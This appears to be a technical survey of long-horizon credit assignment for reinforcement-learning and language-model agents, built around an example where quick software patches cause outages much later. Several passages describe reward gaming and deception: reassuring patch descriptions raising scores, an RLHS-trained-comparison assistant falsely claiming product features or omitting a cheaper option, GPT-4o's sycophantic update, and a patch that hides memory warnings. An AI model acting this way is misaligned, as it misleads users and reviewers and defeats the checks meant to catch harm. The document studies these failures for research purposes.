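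Remembering an event and learning from its consequences are separate abilities. In an easier version of the matching task, the agent saw the coloured square without having to look for it. An agent with an effective horizon of only 25 steps solved this version because it only had to recall the colour at the line-up. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni et al., 2023) tested the two abilities separately in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers helped agents remember observations from up to 1,500 steps earlier but did not improve long-term credit assignment. A language model may therefore have the patch in its context when the servers fail and still not learn to avoid such patches, especially if it is trained with an algorithm such as GRPO, which assigns equal blame to every token.

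Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, use regression instead of memory lookups. A network predicts the reward at each step from the current situation and from everything that came before:

rₜ ≈ b(sₜ) + g(sₜ) × [c(s₀) + c(s₁) + … + c(sₜ₋₁)]

The term b is what the current situation explains, c is the contribution of an earlier moment, and g is a gate between 0 and 1 that lets the past count only where it matters. Once the network has learned c, the agent receives c(s) as an extra reward when it enters situation s, without waiting for the consequence.

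The regression predicts each reward separately, so the rewards for 500 steps of other work don't add noise to the prediction of the outage penalty, as they would in a comparison of total rewards. In a version of the key task with 60 steps of apple collecting, the extra reward peaked when the agent picked up the key and stayed near zero while it collected apples. The same agent without synthetic returns didn't learn to pick up the key consistently.

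If the current situation already shows that the servers are failing, b accounts for the whole penalty and the patch gets no blame, which is a form of explaining away. If two earlier events always occur together, the regression does not determine which gets the credit. The gate also assumes that each earlier moment affects one later moment, so a patch that causes three outages may get the same blame as one that causes a single outage. The regression finds what predicts a penalty, which may differ from what caused it.

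### A ski race with all the penalties at the end

The Atari game Skiing is a standard test of long delays. The player steers a skier downhill through gates. Each missed gate carries a five-second penalty, but the game adds the penalties only at the finish. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) compares several agents, including MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model of the game, and R2D2, which has a recurrent memory. Scores closer to zero are better.

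| Player | Score in Skiing |
|---|---|
| MuZero | −29,968 |
| Random play | −17,098 |
| R2D2, trained on longer sequences | −10,784 |
| R2D2 with γ = 0.9999 | −4,596 |
| Average human | −4,337 |
| Agent57 | −4,203 |
| R2D2 with an adjustable discount | −3,851 |
| Best possible | −3,272 |

MuZero did better than people on 51 of 57 Atari games but worse than random play on Skiing. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57. During training, it tries 32 combinations of discount factor and exploration rate and uses the highest-scoring ones more often. On Skiing, it soon settled on a high discount factor. R2D2 came close to the human score on Skiing with its discount factor fixed at 0.9999, but the same setting made training unstable across the full set of games.

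Agent57 needed 5 billion frames of play to beat the human benchmark on its first 51 games and 78 billion to beat it on Skiing. Badia and colleagues attribute the slower learning on Skiing to the high discount factor, which made the returns vary more. The high discount factor extended the agent's horizon far enough to include the late penalties, but the agent then needed far more data to learn which turns had caused them.

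With synthetic returns, a simpler agent reached the human score in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for Agent57's best run. Without synthetic returns, the simpler agent never learned the game. Raposo and colleagues turned off the game's own reward, so the agent learned only from the estimated contributions. But the published curves show the best 4 of 40 runs, and results varied greatly between runs. The experiment shows that direct credit assignment can greatly reduce the data needed, but not that it does so reliably. Agents have also become more efficient in general. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor to Agent57 that needs about 200 times less experience to reach the human benchmark.

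### When the learner sees only a total

A skier who gets one combined penalty for missing three gates at least knows which run it came from. An agent that repairs software continuously may get even less information. If its only feedback is the number of points lost to outages each month, that total combines failures from patches of different ages without showing which patch caused each failure.

Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) studied a simple version of this situation in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, and each pick earns a random reward. In this version, the rewards arrive after random delays, and the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round. Researchers measure performance by regret, which is how much less the learner earns than if it had always picked the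 best option.

Earlier work had shown that delay alone increases regret fairly little if every late reward comes with a label that identifies the choice behind it. The delay then adds an amount that depends on the expected delay, rather than multiplying the regret. Pike-Burke and colleagues prove that this remains true without the labels, as long as the learner is given the expected delay or an upper limit on it. Their algorithm matches the worst-case regret of a learner that has the labels when the delays have a fixed maximum, and has somewhat larger regret otherwise.

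With enough repetition, a learner can compare quick and careful repairs without labels that trace each outage to the repair that caused it. If the agent makes 50 quick repairs in a row, about nine outages should follow, compared with one after 50 careful repairs. Some failures from the first batch will arrive during the second, but a learner that knows roughly how long failures take to appear can make the batches long enough that the overlap doesn't matter.

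Software repair often violates the assumptions behind this result. In a bandit problem, one choice doesn't affect the rewards of later choices, but a bad patch can make later careful repairs fail. Each option's average reward must also stay the same over time, while a service changes with every release. The learner must also be able to repeat the same choice many times, but a software agent rarely makes exactly the same repair twice. Somebody therefore has to decide which repairs count as the same kind before anyone can compare outage totals.

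## Can looking back from the outcome identify the responsible action?

An engineer investigating an outage starts with the failure and works back to the changes that could have caused it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea in a family of training algorithms. They estimate how likely an earlier action was given the outcome, then divide by how likely the policy was to take that action before the outcome was known.

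Suppose the policy picks the quick repair half the time and the careful repair the other half. Outages follow 18% of quick repairs and 2% of careful ones, so 10% of all episodes contain an outage, and nine in ten of those outages follow a quick repair. Knowing that an outage occurred raises the probability that the agent made the quick repair from 0.5 to 0.9, a ratio of 1.8. The careful repair's ratio is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A ratio above 1 means the action makes the outcome more likely, and a ratio of 1 means it makes no difference.

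The first version of the method weights every later reward by this ratio:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[Σₖ γᵏ × (h(a | s, sₖ) / π(a | s)) × rₖ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, sₖ is the situation k steps later, rₖ is the reward there, and h is the hindsight probability of the action given that situation. The average covers all episodes that start from s, whichever action the agent took. With γ = 1, the outage contributes 0.10 × 1.8 × (−10) = −1.8 points to the quick repair and 0.10 × 0.2 × (−10) = −0.2 to the careful one. These equal their expected penalties. Adding the quick repair's reward of 1 point gives the same totals as before, −0.8 and −0.2.

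The formula works because, by Bayes' rule, the ratio also equals the probability of the outcome after the action divided by the outcome's overall probability. For the quick repair, that is 0.18/0.10, which is again 1.8.

Subtracting 1 from the ratio turns the formula into an advantage:

A(s, a) = r(s, a) − r̄(s) + E[Σₖ (h(a | s, sₖ) / π(a | s) − 1) × γᵏ × rₖ]

where r̄(s) is the policy's average immediate reward. Any reward with a ratio of 1 now drops out. If the points the agent earns for writing documentation don't depend on the repair, the formula multiplies them by zero, however much they vary. This is the noise that forces a Monte Carlo method to average over thousands of episodes. Every outage also improves the estimates for both repairs, whereas a Monte Carlo average for the careful repair can use only the episodes that contain one.

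The hard part is estimating h. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which action the agent took, given the situation at the time and a later situation. Predicting which of two repairs the agent made should be easier than predicting everything a server will do over the next 500 steps. In one of their tests, the first choice determined whether the episode ended in a reward or a penalty, and the steps in between looked the same either way. An agent that bootstrapped from those middle steps could not learn the task. Monte Carlo returns worked but got worse as the researchers added noise, and the hindsight method handled noise best. The chains in these tests were only a few steps long.

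### Conditioning on the total score

A second version replaces the later situation with the total return Z:

A(s, a) = E[(1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, Z)) × Z]

This time the average covers only episodes that start with action a. The total is a single number, which makes it a simpler input than a whole situation, but it includes all the noise from other work. In the noisy test, this version did about as well as the ordinary baseline.

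The formula also requires that the action being assessed could have led to every possible total. The repair example violates this condition if the score consists only of the repair's own point and the outage penalty. A quick repair then ends with 1 or −9 points and a careful one with 0 or −10, so the total shows which repair the agent made, and h is always 1. The formula gives advantages of −0.4 for the quick repair and −0.1 for the careful one, instead of −0.3 and +0.3. Training still moves towards the careful repair, but if the agent already picks the quick repair 90% of the time, the advantages become −0.08 and −0.18, and training moves towards the quick repair.

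### When the outcome contains too much detail

The version that uses later situations has a similar weakness. The state of a service during an outage includes its source code, and the code shows which patch the agent applied, so the hindsight probability of that patch is 1. Both repairs were equally likely beforehand, so the patch's ratio is 2 for every later reward, including the points for documentation.

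Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, proved that when every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the method becomes identical to REINFORCE, the basic Monte Carlo policy gradient. They also found that the version based on total returns is biased in many relevant environments. Their alternative, counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), conditions on the rewarding outcome u instead of the whole situation:

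w(s, a, u) = P(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

The outcome u can be the size of the reward or a learned description of what produced the reward. For the outage, w is +0.8 for the quick repair and −0.8 for the careful one. For documentation, w is zero again because the outcome no longer includes the source code.

COCOA gives the right policy update on average if u contains everything needed to predict the reward and the values of w are exact. In a simplified setting, Meulemans and colleagues proved that the variance is lowest when u contains only the reward.

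The researchers tested this on a one-dimensional version of the key task, with 100 steps of apple collecting between the key and the door. With exact values of w, COCOA learned to pick up the key almost immediately, as fast as an agent that knew the true value of every action. The original hindsight method did barely better than REINFORCE. COCOA still needed the fewest episodes when neural networks had to learn w. Its performance also stayed fairly stable as the researchers increased the distance, while the other methods got worse.

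The size of a reward doesn't always give enough information to tell outcomes apart. When an apple was worth the same as the treasure behind the door, the version of COCOA that identified outcomes by their size did noticeably worse, but the version that used learned descriptions did not. Suppose a failed backup also costs 10 points and happens in 10% of episodes after either repair. An algorithm that is given only "lost 10 points" would estimate w = 0.4 for the quick repair. Each outage then contributes −4 to the quick repair's credit instead of −8, and each failed backup also contributes −4. The average credit is unchanged, but the failed backups add noise to it again.

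Even an exact ratio describes what an action tends to cause, which may not be what caused a particular outage. If every outage that happens after a careful fix would also have happened after a quick patch, then one in nine outages after quick patches would have happened even with a careful fix. The quick patch's ratio is still 1.8 for all nine. This does little harm in training because the average is right, but it can matter to anyone investigating a single failure.

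In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) built a small test of whether algorithms can distinguish skill from luck. In the test, the agent's first action leads either to a branch where its last action determines the reward or to one where a coin flip does. None of the existing methods they tested, including hindsight credit assignment and COCOA, gave the right credit to every action.

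### Credit for single steps in language-model agents

GRPO, the algorithm that does without a value model, gives every token in run i the same advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is the run's score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in a group of runs of the same task.

Dividing by σ can also understate a rare harm. Suppose a group has eight runs, four with each repair, and again count only the repair's own point and the outage penalty. If there is no outage, each quick repair has an advantage of +1 and each careful one −1. If one quick repair leads to an outage, σ rises from 0.5 to about 3.2, and the average advantage of the four quick repairs is −0.24. When the agent picks its repairs at random, 43% of groups contain no outage. Over all groups, the update favours the quick repair even though its expected score is lower. Zhang gives a version of GRPO without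 the division, which avoids this distortion. Large variation in the score from other work would also make σ nearly constant, but it would add noise.

Three methods from 2026 add hindsight to GRPO. Their main tests are ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that matches a description.

The first, HCAPO, comes from *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It uses the language model itself instead of training a separate classifier. After a run, HCAPO adds a successful outcome to the model's prompt and scores each action the model took by the probability the model now assigns to it. The model writes no new text, so this step takes only about 8% of training time. HCAPO then divides each score by the run's average, multiplies the result by the discounted final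 reward, and adds a standardised version to the GRPO advantage.

HCAPO also shortened agents' runs. On WebShop, the average run took about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to the removal of redundant actions. In software repair, shorter runs could be a warning sign, because a backup that the agent never needed also looks redundant after a run in which nothing went wrong.

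Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, showed that the hindsight ratio has a simple form when a task ends in success or failure and each action always leads to the same next situation:

h(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = Φ(s′) / Φ(s)

Here Φ is the probability of eventual success, s is the situation before the action and s′ is the situation after it. GraphHCA estimates Φ by combining eight runs into a graph that merges identical situations. It then credits each step with the change in log Φ from s to s′. The extra calculation takes less than 0.1% of training time.

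If success means no outage, Φ is 0.90 before the repair, 0.82 after the quick one and 0.98 after the careful one. The ratios are 0.91 and 1.09, much closer together than the 1.8 and 0.2 that follow an outage. Success is weak evidence of which repair the agent made, because most quick repairs succeed. GraphHCA rescales the differences between actions taken from the same situation, so it can still rank the careful repair higher, but only if its estimates are good enough. If four of the eight runs contain a quick repair, there is a 45% chance that none of the four leads to an outage.

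GraphHCA also multiplies the estimated probability of success by 0.95 for each remaining step. If the careful repair takes four steps longer than the quick one, its estimate falls to about 0.80, below the quick repair's 0.82, so the step-level credit favours the quick repair.

When Zhu and colleagues judged each situation by its best continuation instead of its average one, a small model's success on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%. A best-case estimate would be much worse for avoiding outages, because even the quick repair can end without an outage.

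The third method, *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026), addresses a weakness in HCAPO, where an action such as opening the error log at the start of a repair can score highly in hindsight just because the model was always likely to take it. RELACE calculates the probability of each action with and without the final outcome in the prompt, and uses the ratio. It then compares actions that different runs took from the same observed situation. On WebShop with a small model, RELACE succeeded 79.4% of the time, compared with 75.8% for a variant that used only the hindsight score.

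The table shows success rates with the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The GRPO figures are the baselines in each method's own paper.

| Method | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, new method | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 77.6% | 91.4% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| GraphHCA | 73.4% | 96.9% | 75.4% | 82.4% |
| RELACE | 83.3% | 97.7% | 75.0% | 82.3% |

All three methods improve on GRPO by about 7 points on WebShop and by 14 to 24 points on ALFWorld. The papers' GRPO baselines differ too much to rank the methods. For example, HCAPO's result on WebShop is below the GRPO baselines in the other two papers.

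Hindsight may also explain only a small part of the gains. GiGPO, an earlier method, compares the results of different actions taken in the same situation, without estimating hindsight probabilities. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, it reached 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop, within about a point of HCAPO. GraphHCA and RELACE beat the best method without hindsight by at most five points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from giving different steps different credit, which several methods can do.

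The tasks are also short. Zhang puts typical ALFWorld and WebShop runs at 5 to 20 turns, so neither benchmark tests whether these methods can connect a repair to an outage 500 steps later.

### Going back and trying the other repair

The most direct way to find out whether a patch causes outages is to return to the moment before the agent applied it and try the alternative. According to Zhang, this works when an evaluator restores the same state, takes a different action in each of two branches, and lets both continue under the same policy, time limit and scoring rule. The average difference in score is then an unbiased estimate of the action's effect under those conditions.

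The result of the comparison depends on when the branches stop. If both stop when the tests pass, the comparison correctly shows that the quick repair is better by 1 point, but if they continue for 500 steps, the quick repair is worse by 0.6.

Restoring the state can also remove much of the noise from other work. Suppose both branches face the same simulated traffic, the other work earns the same points in each, and any traffic that breaks the careful fix also breaks the quick patch. Then about 290 pairs of runs would be enough, instead of 17,400 episodes of each repair. In practice the branches would diverge as the agent reacted to different events, so more pairs would be needed.

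*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes several methods that delete or replace one event in an agent's run, rerun the rest and measure how the result changes. An auditor can use the same procedure to find a faulty step. However, changing one event at a time can mislead when several events act together. If an outage requires both a bad patch and a disabled alarm, removing either one prevents it, so each gets full blame. If either of two bad patches would cause an outage on its own, removing just one doesn't prevent it, so neither gets any blame.

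Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, solve both problems by averaging an action's effect over all combinations of other actions it could join. In both examples each action gets 5 points of blame. The number of combinations doubles with each added action, so Li and colleagues estimate the values from a sample. Their algorithm replays a recorded run with some actions replaced, keeps the recorded events wherever the situation is unchanged and simulates new ones elsewhere. They proved that dividing rewards this way leaves the best policy unchanged. The algorithm learned faster than older methods on three small problems, but it needs a simulator, which for a real service would have to simulate months of traffic.

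Rerunning an agent from even a few steps back can be difficult, because giving a language model the same text again does not restore the database it changed or the website it visited. Zhang therefore recommends running branches that are meant to be identical several times to measure how much they differ by chance.

### What a text log cannot settle

Without restoration, a record of what the agent read, did and achieved may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or harmed. Zhang proves this with an abstract example that is easy to restate in terms of repairs. Suppose a service is under heavy load half the time, and the agent sees the load on a dashboard that the log does not record. The agent makes a careful repair under heavy load and a quick one under light load, and every repair works.

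Two explanations fit this log equally well. In the first, careful repairs always work and quick ones fail under heavy load, so always choosing the careful repair would give a success rate 50 percentage points higher than always choosing the quick one. In the second, quick repairs always work and careful ones fail under light load, so always choosing the careful repair would give a success rate 50 points lower. More logs of the same kind would not help, because the agent never makes the choice that would distinguish them.

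Comparing logged actions can still identify an effect under stronger assumptions. Both actions must occur in the same situation, and nothing hidden may influence both the choice and the result. Training data can come close to meeting these assumptions when the log includes the model's full input and actions are sampled at random from the model's output probabilities. Logs from a deployed agent are more likely to omit relevant information.

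The scores in HCAPO and RELACE are weaker evidence. They measure how a language model's probabilities change when it is given the outcome, and the model can be wrong about what causes outages. Zhang classes HCAPO's results as counterfactuals relative to the model and points out that knowing an outcome does not by itself separate luck from causation. Chakrabarti and Indurthi say RELACE's weights measure relevance rather than causal contribution. The benchmark results show that such scores can still help training, but developers would have to check them against restored runs before using them to decide which action caused a harm.

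### From crediting success to blaming harm

HCAPO and RELACE both multiply the hindsight ratio by the run's reward. If a failed run has a reward of zero, the product is zero at every step. Failure still lowers the run's GRPO advantage, but the hindsight term doesn't help identify which step was responsible. If a developer scored an outage as −10 instead, steps with a high ratio would receive more blame. The published benchmarks measure task success, so they provide little evidence of how well this would work.

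Both methods also remove negative step-level credit from successful runs, so that noisy estimates don't penalize useful actions. Tan and colleagues call this a "do-no-harm" mask. But if a run passes its tests with a bad patch, the mask also removes any negative credit for that patch.

Learning about harm also gets harder as the agent improves. Suppose training has reduced quick repairs from half of all repairs to 5%. Only 2.8% of episodes now contain an outage, and only 32% of those outages follow a quick repair. In 1,000 episodes, a hindsight classifier now has about nine examples of a quick repair followed by an outage, down from 90. The earlier outages are also misleading as training data, because 90% of them followed a quick repair.

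Meulemans and colleagues suggest learning a forward model, which predicts what follows each action, and calculating the contributions from simulated episodes. The chance that a quick repair causes an outage does not depend on how often the agent chooses one, so the model could keep learning from old outages. An evaluator could also restore earlier states and make the quick repair as often as necessary. Collecting 100 outages after quick repairs would take about 560 restored runs, compared with about 11,000 ordinary episodes at the agent's lower rate of quick repairs.

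Hindsight doesn't help with an outage that is missing from the record. If the score becomes final when the tests pass, every run looks like a success and the ratios are all 1. Human raters who judge a repair in hindsight also depend on someone recording what happened next.

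## Can a reward include harm that appears after the rating?

If a reviewer scores a repair as soon as its tests pass, an outage 500 steps later cannot change that score. The reward horizon is the latest moment at which events can still affect the reward for an action. In this example, it is the moment of the review.

A reviewer can account for an outage before it happens by estimating how likely it is. If the reviewer correctly expects outages after 18% of quick repairs and 2% of careful ones, quick repairs score −0.8 and careful ones −0.2, the same as their averages would be if the reviewer waited to see which repairs led to outages. These scores are also less noisy, because every quick repair loses 1.8 points instead of 18% of them losing 10.

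However, the forecast depends partly on what the agent writes about its patch. If the reviewer puts the chance of an outage at p, the quick repair scores 1 − 10p, which is higher than the careful repair's −0.2 whenever p is below 12%. An agent that describes its quick patch as thoroughly tested might lower the reviewer's estimate from 18% to 10%, and the quick repair would then score higher. The score rises by 0.1 for each percentage point the description takes off the estimate, whether or not the description is true, and an honest warning that raises the estimate lowers the score at the same rate. Training makes high-scoring descriptions more frequent, so it favors reassuring ones even if the agent never plans to deceive the reviewer.

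### Rewards based on first impressions

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o used a reward based on users' ratings, which could miss harm that appeared later because people can rate an answer before they act on it. Some of the model's behaviour after the update, such as urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions, could harm users after the conversation ended.

OpenAI believes that the update's changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. When rewards are combined in a weighted sum, a change in the weights can make the total favor flattery. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score on the primary signal by 1 point and raises its score from users' ratings by 3 points. Flattery then increases the total reward once the ratings make up more than a quarter of the total weight.

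The trials before release had about as short a horizon as the new reward. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model trained to win immediate approval was likely to do well. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday early usage and internal signals had made the problem clear. It changed the model's system prompt that night, before the rollback. The company has since promised to hold back a release over qualitative concerns even when trials with users look good.

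OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and blamed a combination of several changes. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse. The incident therefore doesn't show how much harm the ratings caused on their own.

### What a preference between two clips means

Developers often train reward models on people's choices between two short clips of an agent's behaviour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, 2022) asked whether those choices reflect only what happens in the clips or also what people expect to happen next. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, a car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. Only the scrape is penalised within the clips, yet most people would probably prefer the car that avoids the crash.

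Nearly all earlier work assumed that people compare the sums of rewards within the clips, R₁ and R₂, with some noise:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

Knox and colleagues propose replacing each sum with the clip's regret, which measures how far the agent's actions fell short of the best ones available:

regret = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V\* is the value of a situation under the best policy, and Q\* is the expected return of an action if the agent acts optimally afterwards. Both include everything that comes after the clip.

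If a clip of each repair ends when the tests pass, the rewards in it add up to 1 for the quick repair and 0 for the careful one, so the usual formula predicts that 73% of people prefer the quick repair. The quick repair's regret is 0.6 and the careful repair's is 0, so the regret formula predicts that 65% prefer the careful one.

Knox and colleagues tested which formula fits better by having crowdworkers compare clips of a delivery agent moving around a grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 points and running into a sheep lost 50. The regret formula predicted people's choices better, and reward functions learned with it led to policies that matched human interests better. But the formula relies on people recognising good decisions, and Knox and colleagues point out that this is less true where people have less expertise. The sheep were easy to see, whereas few reviewers can predict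 an outage from a patch that has just passed its tests.

When raters do look ahead, a reward model built on the assumption that they don't will count their expectations as part of the immediate reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mistake. The mistake would be harmless here if the raters' expectations were perfect, because the quick repair would get −0.6 immediately and the careful one 0, much as if RUDDER had moved the penalty. If their expectations are wrong, the error becomes part of the reward, and later events don't correct it.

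Asking people to compare outcomes can also fail to capture how strongly they prefer one to another. Someone comparing finished repairs would always rank a quick repair without an outage first, then a careful one without an outage, then a quick one with an outage, then a careful one with an outage. The ranking is the same whether the penalty for an outage is 5 points or 10, but the quick repair is better on average with a 5-point penalty and the careful one with a 10-point penalty. Knox and colleagues prove with a similar example that perfectly consistent choices between single outcomes may not determine the best policy, even with unlimited data. Inconsistent choices help because people make fewer mistakes when the difference is large, so the frequency of mistakes indicates its size.

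For language models, a clip is usually a single response. Under the usual formula, the discount factor does not affect choices between single responses, so the data contain no information about how much weight to give later consequences.

### Rating after a simulated outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, gave raters a simulated outcome to judge instead of asking them to predict one. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, replaces what they call the foresight value of a conversation with its hindsight value:

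foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the person's beliefs

hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the simulator's beliefs

Here s is the true state of the world, such as the resolution of a television, and z is the person's state of mind after the conversation. U is the benefit the person gets from acting in that world, with later benefits discounted. Both formulas include z because good advice should change what people do. In the foresight value, z also determines what the person believes about the television, so an assistant can raise the value by making false claims. The hindsight value removes that second effect.

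The main test was a simulated shop with ten kinds of product. In each conversation, a customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see all the details, but the customer had to ask about the features. The customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement had −1. For a suitable product, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

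The assistants were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and outcomes and made 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations for training. In the ordinary version, it compared conversations immediately after the customer's decision, but in the main version of RLHS it was first told whether the product met the requirement.

With Llama-2-7B and PPO, ordinary training brought the average rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. RLHS led to a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher utility, +0.18. Liang and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on a fixed set of comparisons without a reward model. Ordinary training with DPO led to a utility of −0.51, so PPO, which keeps generating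 and scoring new answers, did more harm with the same kind of feedback.

They then had 200 people test two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Each participant was randomly assigned one of the two models, asked it about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

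| Measure | Ordinary training | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, so a company that compared them by asking customers at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer either. But one of them left customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

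### Why the simulator must not hear the sales pitch

If the simulator's prompt includes the conversation, and the assistant has falsely said that a television has 8K resolution, the simulator may write a story in which a happy customer watches it in 8K. The false claim would then increase the reward twice, by persuading the customer and by changing the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues therefore let the conversation affect the simulated outcome only through the customer's choice, so it cannot change the product's features.

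The simulator can still be wrong. When Liang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to simulate outcomes for its own training with PPO, the utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator but still far above −0.71. Keeping the simulator independent only removes the incentive to mislead it with words. If it underestimates the risk of quick repairs and predicts outages after 10% of them, the quick repair still scores 0 and beats the careful one. Training would then favour patches that the simulator wrongly predicts are safe.

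Separating claims from actions is also harder in software. A simulator has to read the patch to predict whether it will fail, and the patch may contain comments in which the agent claims the patch is safe. A developer could remove the comments, run the code and simulate traffic, but that takes much more work than looking up a television's resolution.

Raters can also judge only what the simulation shows them. In one test, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with RLHS recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one and didn't mention a suitable model for $770. The customer bought the $950 model, which did have adjustable racks. Since customers in training learned only about the product they had bought, an assistant could leave out a better option without losing any reward.

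Harm that comes later than the simulation is missing too. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (largest reward − smallest reward) / (1 − γ)

This limit shrinks as N grows only because γ discounts later harm, and with γ = 1 there is no limit. With γ = 0.999 and rewards between −10 and 1, the simulation would have to run for about 9,300 steps before the limit fell below one point.

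The shopping results are weak evidence about rare harm, because a product either has the required feature or it doesn't. If a rater saw one simulated outcome of each repair and always preferred the better one, the quick repair would win about 82% of the time. A reward model given only the repairs would then wrongly learn to favour the quick one, even though hindsight had made the feedback accurate. The rater could instead compare 50 simulated outcomes of each repair at once, enough to reveal the extra outages.

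The training data also came entirely from simulated people. In a separate check, the larger model's preferences matched those of the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios, and its purchasing decisions matched theirs 95% of the time. These were simple purchases with one stated requirement, so the check doesn't measure how well a model would predict people's reactions to months of advice.

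### Early signs of a late outcome

Instead of simulating a late outcome, a developer can reward an early sign of it. Medical researchers do something similar when they use the size of a tumour as a surrogate for survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Y is the long-term outcome, S is the set of early measurements, and X is what researchers knew about a person beforehand. Researchers estimate the index from old records in which Y is known. In a new experiment, they calculate it for each participant and compare the averages of the treated and untreated groups.

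The comparison gives the long-term effect under three conditions. Treatment assignment must be random, or as good as random given X. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the early measurements. The same measurements must predict the same outcome in the old records and the new experiment.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in Riverside, California. The programme raised the average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. They built the index from records in three other places and, using only the first year and a half of Riverside data, estimated an effect of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over that period would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points. With only three months of data, the index gave an estimate of 1.1 points, so the method needs enough time for informative signs to appear.

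In the repair example, suppose old logs show that the servers issue a memory warning soon after 45% of quick repairs and 5% of careful ones. Outages follow 40% of these warnings and never happen without one. A developer who subtracts 4 points for each warning gives quick repairs an average score of −0.8 and careful ones −0.2. This reward is correct on average and arrives hundreds of steps before any outage.

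Now suppose the agent discovers a quick patch that also raises the threshold for memory warnings. Warnings fall to 5%, but outages still follow 18% of these repairs. The score is now 1 − 0.2 = +0.8, while the true value is still −0.8. The patch affects outages in a way that the warnings no longer capture, which breaks the second condition. The old records didn't show this problem because nobody was trying to avoid warnings when those records were made.

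Companies that run websites often face this problem because they test changes for days or weeks but care about results over months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, many of them from online platforms. One participant described how a team might find that engagement at seven days predicts engagement at 60 days, and then send users a notification every seven days. Seven-day engagement rises, but it no longer predicts engagement at 60 days.

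The workshop's experts nevertheless agreed that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. In an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks matched decisions made after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions often involve the quality of content, where a developer worried about harm would look. For a random group of users, Facebook stopped using some quality signals, including ones against clickbait, to rank posts. The group was more active than other users by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the same pattern, in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls, as the surrogate paradox.

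Early and late effects may also agree less for harmful changes. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies tend to stop obviously bad experiments early. There are therefore more long-term data on changes that looked good, and researchers usually have to assume that an index works equally well for changes that looked bad.

An index can still be a better training target than raw early results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked a surrogate index against 18 months of actual revenue. After the first month, the index's estimates of the treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months. A policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform existing practice.

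Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) used early signs as rewards at Pinterest, a website where people browse and save images, in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. They looked for behaviour within a session that predicted whether occasional users would become regular ones. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth were good predictors. Clicking on many images seemed to be a good sign, but became a bad one once the researchers accounted for how many images each person had seen.

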